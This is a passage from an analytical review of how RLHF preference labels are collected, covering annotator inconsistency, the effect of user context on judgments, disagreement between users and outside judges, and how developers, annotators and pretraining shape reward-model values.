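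The more consistent half also gave higher harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise, since it goes with more permissive judgments. The scale's upper limit could account for some of this link. For example, a lenient annotator might score five prompts in a harmful theme at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five milder prompts at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Her ratio for the harmful theme is 0.27. A stricter annotator scores every prompt 30 points higher but can't go above 100, so four of her five scores in the theme are 100. Her average over all ten prompts is 79 instead of 55. Because of the cap, her ratio for the harmful theme is only 0.04, which makes her look much more consistent.

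Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't remove this ceiling effect, but it can also work in the opposite direction. If the five milder prompts also form a theme, the ratio there is 0.48 for the stricter annotator and 0.27 for the lenient one, so the two effects nearly cancel. The overall result depends on how many themes are harmful enough to push scores to the top of the scale. The researchers report no check for this, but they could repeat the analysis without the prompts that most people scored near 100.

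### Inattention, noise and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these annotators were not simply careless, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest handled clear-cut prompts sensibly. The equivalent pairs offer some support for this. General carelessness should have affected all three pairs, but only 5% of annotators gave very different scores to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, compared with more than 20% on each of the technical pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that inconsistency in PRISM varied with content, but this is weaker evidence because content helped to define the categories.

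Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise. The researchers are open to extending those models, but point out that the usual ones assume random errors, while a change of wording can shift many people's ratings the same way. Purely random labels do less damage. If 73% of people with a view prefer answer A, and a fifth of all labels are coin tosses, the recorded share for A is

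0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.684

so A still wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1 to 0.77.

Testing for unstable labels can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that in a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, so that people don't answer from memory. Adding reworded questions costs more, and a full study with interviews and delayed retests could double the cost.

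Unlike the golden-label check, repeated items compare an annotator's labels with her own earlier ones. This avoids penalising her for consistently picturing a less common user, but it also fails to detect when she consistently pictures the wrong user.

RLHF has produced useful models despite these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the flaws may be harmless in typical use, or that models may learn sound patterns from noisy labels. Evaluations may also miss the damage because they rely on the same kind of human judgment. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels improves a reward model. A direct test would be to train one reward model on stable labels and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare how well each predicts the choices of people who asked the questions for their own purposes.

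## Does knowing the user's situation change the judgment?

Suppose an annotator prefers the answer that suggests looking for another job, then learns that the user's visa depends on her employer. The annotator would probably change her mind. Nobody disputes that this can happen, but the four views imply different rates.

If pooled labels are good enough, telling annotators about the user should change few verdicts, and the changes should mostly cancel out over a large dataset. Researchers who want to model the missing context would expect more reversals, and would expect annotators who know the facts to agree more with one another and with the user. If Arzberger and colleagues are right, the facts would help only partly, because a written description omits much of a situation. If many labels aren't preferences, annotators should often change their verdicts even when they learn nothing new,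 and an irrelevant detail might sway them about as much as an important one.

### Adding context to benchmark prompts

Pitis and colleagues' reversal dataset showed that reward models can follow a stated context, but it did not show whether human judges change their minds when given one. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested both people and AI judges. They took 3,580 prompts, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, from five datasets used to compare language models. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether it would help to know more about the user or the purpose of each prompt. All three models answered yes for 1,881 prompts, or 53%.

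InstructGPT's annotators marked only 7.9% of prompts as ambiguous. That figure depends partly on what counts as ambiguous, since a fact about the user can help someone write a better answer without changing which of two existing answers is better.

The models also supplied the missing context by writing follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be whether the user has high blood pressure. For a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, one was about the budget. Malaviya and colleagues kept the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per prompt on average. They then had GPT-4o pick one answer to each so that the answers together described a consistent user. People who checked a sample of 154 prompts considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

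The experiment had three conditions. In the first, neither the models answering the prompt nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, both did. The researchers compared three pairs of models, each pair with neighbouring places on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each pair in each condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

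People agreed more when they had the context. Across the three pairs, their agreement ranged from 66% to 71% without it, 71% to 75% when only the judges had it, and 74% to 76% when the models had it too. The increases ranged from about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of the six was statistically significant. AI judges' agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

These agreement scores are easy to misread. Each is the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict, so the score is already 67% when two judges out of three agree. Three people tossing coins between two answers would average 75%. If they also called a tie a tenth of the time, they would average about 69%, and with a fifth of verdicts as ties, about 65%. The judges without context were therefore hardly more consistent than people guessing. (InstructGPT's figure of 72.6% counts how often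 two annotators agree, so coin tosses would give 50%.)

The low score could mean that judges pictured different users, or that they had no real preference between two closely matched answers. The improvement with context doesn't show which, because the judges who saw the context also had to check each answer against every listed requirement before giving an overall verdict. People who have just completed the same checklist may agree more because they are counting the same things. A group that used a checklist of general qualities, with no information about the user, would have separated the effect of the context from the effect of the checklist.

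### Which rankings reversed

The abstract of *Contextualized Evaluations* says that context can reverse the ranking of two models. With human judges, the ranking reversed only when the models also received the context. The table shows the first model's lead in each pair, in percentage points. A negative number means the second model won more often.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Only judges see context | Judges and models see context |
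|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| | AI | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| | AI | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | AI | +16 | −6 | +28 |

When people judged, GPT-4o lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash by almost the same margin whether or not they knew the context. GPT-4o won once both models had the context, and Gemma likewise overtook Jamba. But the answers had changed, so these reversals mainly show that GPT-4o and Gemma made better use of the context. They don't show that people judged the same text differently.

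No human ranking reversed when only the judges saw the context, which is the condition closest to preference annotation. In the same condition, AI judges reversed two rankings and turned a near-tie into a lead for Llama. The prompt for AI judges with context helps explain this, because it told them to check each requirement and then choose the answer that incorporated more of them. A model that happened to satisfy more requirements would therefore win.

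The human results are also imprecise. Without context, GPT-4o had 33 wins to Gemini's 40, with nine ties, and that deficit could easily be chance. When everyone had context, GPT-4o won 48 to 30.

A ranking can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change, as long as the changes go in both directions. But when only the judges received the context, Claude's lead over Llama fell from 21 points to 9, and ties rose from 4% to 18%.

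But not every changed verdict is due to context. Suppose each judge independently picks the generally preferred answer 77% of the time. A majority of three then picks it 87% of the time, and two separate panels with identical information reach opposite verdicts on

2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 23%

of comparisons. A study that finds a quarter of verdicts changing after judges learn the context has therefore found almost nothing, unless it also measures how many change without it.

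### Reasons based on style, and the default user

Malaviya and colleagues asked judges to explain their choices. GPT-4o then sorted the explanations by whether they were about an answer's surface, such as its tone, length or formatting, or its content, such as accuracy and relevance. The share about surface features was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when judges had the context.

One would expect this if annotators fall back on style when they don't know what the user needs. However, the content category included fit with the context, and judges who had just checked the requirements one by one were likely to mention them. People's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones, as Polanyi's examples suggest.

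The researchers also tried to find out which users a model's answers suit when the prompt includes no information about the user. GPT-4o answered prompts without this context, up to 1,000 for each of several characteristics, including age, income and culture. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer was to different groups. The answers appeared to suit people with a basic knowledge of the subject better than experts. They also appeared to suit Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

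If this is right, the default user resembles the office worker who can change jobs without much risk. But the human check was weak. People rated answers to 25 prompts for each of three characteristics, and the researchers measured how closely their ordering matched Gemini's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about wealthier users rests largely on Gemini's judgments of what people with less money need. Malaviya and colleagues say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and AI judges. The study also doesn't show where the pattern came from, because a model could learn it from its original training text as well as from annotators.

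### Why annotators disagree

Another way to estimate the effect of missing context is to try to work out why annotators disagreed on some comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, which leaves out most close calls, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

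The researchers read samples of 50 to 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
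| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the software in the first person, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. The user could have wanted either. Disagreements about safety refusals appear only in the MultiPref sample, probably because that dataset includes provocative prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

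By a rough estimate, underspecified prompts visibly divide annotators in about 8% of all comparisons in MultiPref (20% of 39%) and about 5% in HelpSteer2 (22% of 24%). The 20% and 22% shares come from small samples, so each could be off by about ten points in either direction.

Even a precise count of the disagreements caused by missing context would understate its effect. If all the annotators picture the same kind of user, they may agree for that reason, and the pair never enters the sample of disagreements. Some disagreements attributed to other causes may also be about context. Zhang and colleagues class length, format and technical level as style and attribute differences over them to individual taste. Malaviya and colleagues count the same features as missing context, because a user who wants two sentences and a user who wants a full explanation need different answers. An annotator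 who prefers the shorter of two answers could be expressing her own taste or guessing how much time the user has. Telling annotators what the user wants would resolve the disagreement only in the second case.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that most disagreements reflect annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader could find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if both annotators had chosen at random. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately and agreed moderately well, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the researchers read the pairs in similar ways, but the annotators may have had other reasons for their choices.

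The paper's results on reward models don't depend on those causes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models gave closer scores to the two answers in pairs that strongly divided annotators than in pairs that didn't. The models told the two kinds of pair apart between 40% and 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance, even when the researchers trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice. A reward model may therefore favour one answer as strongly when annotators are split as when they agree.

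Models that learned a range of values did better. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version distinguished the two kinds of pair 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted annotators' preferences poorly. Zhang and colleagues improved it by also training on ties and on how strongly people preferred an answer, information that OpenAI and Anthropic discarded in 2022. Their version reached 62% and 58% and predicted choices as well as an ordinary reward model. These gains are modest, and a developer using such a model to find prompts that need more context would still miss many.

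AI judges were no better at recognising disputed cases. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, AI judges gave answers that asked the user to clarify an average score of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations. A chatbot that asked the engineer about her circumstances before giving career advice might therefore score worse than one that gave her a varied list.

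### Users and outside judges

None of this shows whether annotators choose what the user would have chosen. To find out, researchers need ratings from both the user and people who only read the conversation.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected ratings from both users and outside judges. Over 45 days in 2021 and 2022, 51 people at a university brought their own questions to what looked like a search assistant. Twenty-five other people played the assistant, because the researchers didn't think existing systems were good enough. The users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. The judges, in groups of three, then read the conversations and tried to rate them from the user's point of view.

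When all three judges agreed on whether a user was satisfied, they were correct about 91% of the time. When they split two to one, the user agreed with the lone judge in 36% of conversations. A majority vote was therefore much less reliable when the judges disagreed, which is when a developer would want to use one.

The judges also discussed the conversations they disagreed about. Before any revision, their agreement on whole conversations was slightly worse than chance, at −0.13 on the same scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they revised their ratings and talked them over, it rose to 0.96. Yet this hardly helped them predict users' preferences. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently and checked whether the judges ranked them in the same order as the user had. Before any revision, the judges matched the user 71% or 77%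 of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the judges' ratings. After the discussion, the figures were 71% and 72%.

This is strong evidence against using agreement as a measure of quality. The judges persuaded one another without learning anything more about the user.

The user's and the judges' ratings differed by at least two points in 33 conversations, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of these. Eight users complained that the answers were too short, and three that they were too long. Two said that the assistant had one-sided views, and two that it was slow to reply. Some of these complaints depend on what the user already knew or how much time they had, which judges can't see in a transcript. But many are about length, and a judge who knew the user's situation could still disagree with them about that.

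*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in how people perceive style. In the study, 39 crowdworkers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or a Llama model, then rated how much they liked each conversation and how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outside judges answered the same questions as if they were the user.

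Users who felt that the chatbot matched their style liked the conversation more. The correlation was 0.75 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.67 for conversations about facts. Outside judges' ratings of style were only weakly related to what users liked, and had no clear relationship to users' own ratings of style. One user who was excited about moving house gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the judges gave it an average of 3.67.

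The high correlations may partly reflect a halo effect, in which someone who enjoyed a conversation rates everything about it highly. Users' scores for empathy and engagement were also closely related to how much they liked the conversation. The outside judges disagreed a lot with one another, which would weaken any relationship between their average ratings and the users'. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people can take a user's perspective when asked.

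*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and often-cited comparison, is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3 and similar models. It found that people who corrected AI-written summaries considered those from the largest instruction-trained GPT-3 model the most helpful and edited them the least. Outside judges, however, said that a smaller model's summaries were more faithful to the original documents, by 89% to 65%. Both groups may have been right, because they were answering different questions, and a faithful summary can still be a poor starting point for someone who has to rewrite it.

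Lee and colleagues also had 350 people solve crosswords with a model's help. On all five puzzles, people rated the same large model the most helpful. But it led to significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another its users did worse. The researchers suspected that people trusted confident but false answers. The comparison included no outside judges, but it shows that users can be wrong about whether an answer helped them.

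Judging for someone else remains difficult with newer systems. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or rated the two about the same. They agreed only 47% of the time, and 22% of the ratings were ties. The study compared outside judges with one another and with AI judges, so it can't show which of them understood the user.

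These studies show that outside judges often misjudge what users want, but they don't show why. In the Chu and Numaya studies, judges saw the conversations but no separate account of the user's circumstances. Missing facts or differences in taste could explain their mistakes. Malaviya and colleagues supplied such facts, but about invented users, who could not say which answer they preferred.

### An experiment that would settle it

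A decisive study would combine the two approaches. People would bring questions they needed answered, such as the career prompt, and choose between two answers written from the question alone. They would then explain their circumstances in a short interview. A week later they would compare the same two answers again, which would show how stable their preferences were.

The researchers would randomly assign outside judges to four groups, all comparing the same answers. One group would see only the prompt, and another would also see the user's real circumstances. A third would see the circumstances of a different person who had sent a similar prompt, and the last would see irrelevant facts of about the same length. No group would fill in a checklist. Each group would need several judges per comparison so that the researchers could measure how often judges with the same information disagree.

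The main result would be how often each group chose the answer that the user chose:

- If pooled labels are good enough, the majority of the group with only the prompt would match most users, and the real circumstances would add little.
- If the missing context can be modelled, judges who knew the real circumstances would match users much more often than those who saw only the prompt, and judges with another person's circumstances would do worse.
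- If written facts can't convey a situation, the judges who knew the real circumstances would still match users much less often than users matched their own earlier choices.
- If many labels aren't preferences, users would often contradict their own earlier choices, and irrelevant facts would change judges' verdicts about as much as real ones.

More than one of these could be true, depending on the kind of prompt, so the researchers should report results separately for factual questions, creative requests and personal advice.

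The study wouldn't have to be very large. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% in how often judges match users would take about 1,400 comparisons per group, by the usual standards for statistical tests. At the $1.75 per example that Malaviya and colleagues paid, judging each comparison once in all four groups would cost about $9,800, and judging each three times would cost about $29,000. Finding enough people with real questions who are willing to describe their circumstances would probably be harder than paying the judges.

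The crossword results are a reason to follow up with the users as well. Suppose the engineer chooses the advice to resign, follows it, and loses her right to stay in the country. An outside judge who knew about her visa and preferred the other answer would count as wrong in the main result, even though the judge understood her interests better than she did.

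## Whose values end up in the data and in the model?

Suppose a chatbot answers the career prompt by telling almost everyone to make the best of their current job. Annotators who admire loyalty may have rewarded that advice, but it could also come from the developers who designed the training, or from text the model learned from before annotators saw its answers.

### Seven routes

| Route | Who controls it | How it could favour staying in a job |
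|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whoever writes or selects them | Most ask how to enjoy a job, and few ask how to leave one |
| Candidate answers | The developer | Both answers recommend staying, so nobody can choose leaving |
| Guidelines | The developer | They tell annotators to mark down risky advice |
| Recruitment | The developer and its vendors | The vendor hires people who have never needed to resign |
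| Judgment | The annotators | They think that resigning shows weak character |
| Pooling | The developer | A 60% majority for staying decides the answer for everyone |
| Pretrained model | Whoever trained it | The text it learned from praised perseverance |

Annotators fully control only one of these. They sometimes share control of another, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts.

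In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) write the chance of getting a particular record in a preference dataset as a product:

P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and answers)

Annotators' values, the guidelines, and the developer's hiring decisions all affect the last term. Pooling and the pretrained model matter later, when the developer trains on the records.

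### Why counting values can mislead

An auditor who reads only the answers that annotators chose can get the annotators' values backwards. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to career questions recommend staying, and the developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently. Both answers recommend staying in 64% of comparisons, and exactly one does in 32%. When they have a real choice, the annotators pick the advice to leave three times out of four. The share of chosen answers that recommend staying is then

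0.64 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.72

The auditor would conclude that these annotators favour staying, when they favour leaving by three to one. The auditor would find the mistake by comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones, 88% of which recommend staying.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about annotators from a count of values. The researchers searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on "human value" and sorted the results into seven categories. Five of the researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparisons. Their agreement on 200 items that all five had coded was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

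They used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on all of HH-RLHF, WebGPT (a set of OpenAI comparisons) and Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions with answers written by GPT-4). People checked 500 of the classifications and found 84% correct. The table shows the two most common values and the rarest.

| Value | HH-RLHF sample, coded by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
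|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

In the hand-coded sample, duty and accountability made up 9.5%, civility and tolerance 7.6%, empathy and helpfulness 6.1%, and well-being and peace 5.9%.

Many of these codes describe what a person asked for. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, and one about losing ten pounds quickly counts as well-being. A developer who collected more questions about discrimination would probably raise the share coded as justice without changing any annotator's values.

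The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical. If every annotator had made the opposite choice, the columns would swap and the audit would reach the same conclusion. This doesn't show that annotators had no influence, because the classifier probably missed many of the replies they were choosing between. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each. The other two audits didn't use annotators' choices. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified each question with the first of its two answers, whichever one the annotator preferred.

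They also found that some of the chosen replies were offensive, including one that answered a sexist question by proposing a new definition of "woman". But they quote only the chosen reply, and the annotator may have chosen it because the alternative was worse.

The audit is better evidence about coverage. In HH-RLHF, 1.8% of the comparisons, or roughly 3,000, are about justice and rights, so a reward model has few examples of how people judge answers on those subjects.

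### Features that predict choices

Movva and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying how the two answers in a pair differ. Their software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into simpler parts, describes this difference using 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. GPT-5 reads pairs in which a feature is strong and gives the feature a name, such as "uses emojis". The researchers use annotators' choices only after the features are named, to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen over another of the same length.

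The features found before that last step are the dataset's measurable preferences. If both answers always recommend staying in a job, the labels can't show what annotators think about leaving. Developers have a lot of control over which preferences are measurable. Participants in PRISM and in Community Alignment, another public dataset, got the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in what they recommend, such as a luxury option or a cheap one.

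The expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer people chose. The table lists a few from four of the study's seven datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
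| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

HH-RLHF's annotators seem to value safety more than LMArena's visitors do, but they also had different instructions. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers had to identify the more harmful reply, so they would have marked down a reply that helped with a crime whatever they thought of refusals. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers from different models, so comparing the datasets can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

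After reading examples behind the sustainability result, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these prompts. Someone who asks where to eat, for example, may not want a paragraph about carbon emissions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability in general, including for people who asked about it, and so end up with a value that its annotators didn't hold.

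Training on the preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF may push a model towards giving the engineer five ideas straight away instead of asking what she could lose by resigning. The workers who made those choices knew why they had written their own prompts, so they may have had little use for such a question.

Some of these features seem to match people's reasons. For 60% of the written explanations in Community Alignment, at least one active feature matched what the annotator had said, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. When used to predict choices, the features also achieve about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. These results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a feature caused anyone's choice. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results apply only to the more subjective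 part of each dataset.

Pooling annotators' choices also affects whose preferences a model learns. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to favour lists, despite that minority's preference.

### What shows up in the reward scores

A reward model may not pick up a pattern in its training data, so it makes sense to examine its scores directly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the answers in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. Developers wanted to reward two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone, which a model might learn to reward by accident.

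The researchers then fitted this equation to each model's scores:

score = baseline for the pair + Σ (β × feature) + error

A feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not, and its β is called the feature imprint. The baseline accounts for whatever the two answers in a pair share, such as the prompt, so β estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

For harmlessness, β rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while for eloquence it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By the Bradley-Terry formula, if two answers differed only in harmlessness, the harmless one would have a 30% chance of winning under the first model and an 89% chance under the second. If they differed only in eloquence, the more eloquent one's chance would fall from 80% to 69%.

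Training on HH-RLHF therefore moved the scores towards what Anthropic wanted. This doesn't show that the annotators' own values caused the shift, because the second model received new prompts, answers and labels at once, and the labels came from people whom Anthropic had asked to judge helpfulness and harm.

Even after this training, the model scored the annotator's rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but much of it may be ordinary noise. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their crowdworkers, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs.

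Tone also had some effect. Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell three points, to 71%. The reward model was more likely to switch to the rejected answer when the rewrite made the chosen one sound less positive. The researchers suggest that such tendencies could come from pretraining, but they couldn't test this without the pretraining data. They also found that some features were unstable when a different AI model did the marking.

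### Changing the labels, and changing the people

Movva and colleagues tested how the labels alone affect a reward model. In LMArena comparisons where one answer refused a request and the other complied, often with something harmful, visitors had usually picked the answer that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a new reward model, keeping everything else the same. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests.

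This shows that a fairly small number of labels can strongly affect a reward model. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would differ if the developer had hired different people.

The PRISM dataset provides some evidence on whose values end up in preference data. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the census in the UK and the US, then ran 33 smaller studies in other countries so that no region would dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

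The ranking of the 21 models depended on who took part. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa. The models are now old, so the only result that still matters is that the ranking changed with the participants.

The subject of the conversation also changed the ranking. The model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This complicates the comparison between countries, because participants wrote their own prompts and people from different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects. For instance, Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did. Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by balancing the three types of conversation.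 They also found that people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed. Chance may also explain some of the changes in ranking, since results from random samples of 100 people varied a good deal.

They also simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how other participants had rated it. When only men in the US sample chose, the outcome tended to be worse for everyone else. Compared with models chosen by representative groups, those chosen by groups of 100 White participants did slightly better for the US sample as a whole but worse for participants who weren't White, a loss that an overall average would have hidden.

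No single model was most people's first choice. Participants in the US sample preferred the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

These results show that recruitment can change which existing model wins. Kirk and colleagues didn't train models on different groups' ratings, so they can't say how much a group's preferences would affect the answers of a model trained on them.

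### A slight preference for certain words

Chatbots' vocabulary may show traces of annotators' taste. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 scientific abstracts: Base, which had no preference training, and Instruct, which did. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the Base version. It used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the Base version did.

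To test whether people like such words, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same subject at similar length, but one used many of the words that the Instruct version favours and the other used few. The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators there. Almost half failed attention checks or other quality standards, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

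Training can magnify a small preference. In theory, it changes the chance of each answer to

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a gap in score of about 0.1. If k is 10, an answer with that advantage becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival. To become 84 times as likely, it would need a k of about 44, even if a single word accounted for the whole preference. So annotators' taste may explain part of the rise, but other changes between the two versions probably contributed, unless people like some words much more than this average suggests. Llama Instruct also had training in following instructions and in safety. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause, but they acknowledge that other factors need study.

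The experiment also can't show whose taste it measured. It had no comparison group from another region, so the result is equally consistent with a regional preference and with a liking for formal words that most readers share.

### What the pretrained model brings

In the formula above, the original model affects the result through the chance it gave each answer before training. It can also affect the score, because developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the original model's values remain after this adaptation.

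Researchers used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the reward models were built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers compared words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about communion, meaning relationships with other people, such as "love" and "family". The ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

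Those reward models had different training data, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It was smaller in models trained on more data, and took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly disappear. In an extra test with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap with Llama or Gemma.

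The annotators' choices can't explain these differences, because both reward models were trained on exactly the same choices. Pretraining is a likely source, though the starting models were Instruct versions, which had already been trained further. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern in the words to which they gave high probability, which is good evidence that the pattern began in pretraining.

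Preference data can be scarce enough for this to matter. Anthropic's first round of collection produced about 86,000 comparisons, fewer than the two small models needed. But the 100,000 figure may not apply to other models or values, or to longer answers. Christian and colleagues worked mainly with one-word answers and trained models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. They didn't test whether a Llama-based reward model would be more likely to tell the nurse to resign.

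### Separating annotators from designers and pretraining

Counting values, as Obi and colleagues do, gives the weakest evidence about annotators because the counts can be the same whatever annotators choose. Features that predict annotators' choices are better evidence, but the instructions and the available answers can also make a feature predictive. A change in reward scores after training shows that something in the dataset affected the model, but not which part.

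The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Christian and colleagues changed only the starting model, and Movva and colleagues changed only the labels. Neither study changed only the annotators. PRISM comes closest in how it recruited participants, but it only ranks existing models. In OpenAI's test, reward models predicted the choices of held-out annotators almost as well as those of the annotators whose data they were trained on. This suggests that swapping people within one pool makes little difference, but it is much weaker evidence about hiring from a different population. The evidence for pretraining as a source of values is therefore stronger than the evidence for annotators' own values, though this may only reflect which experiments researchers have run.

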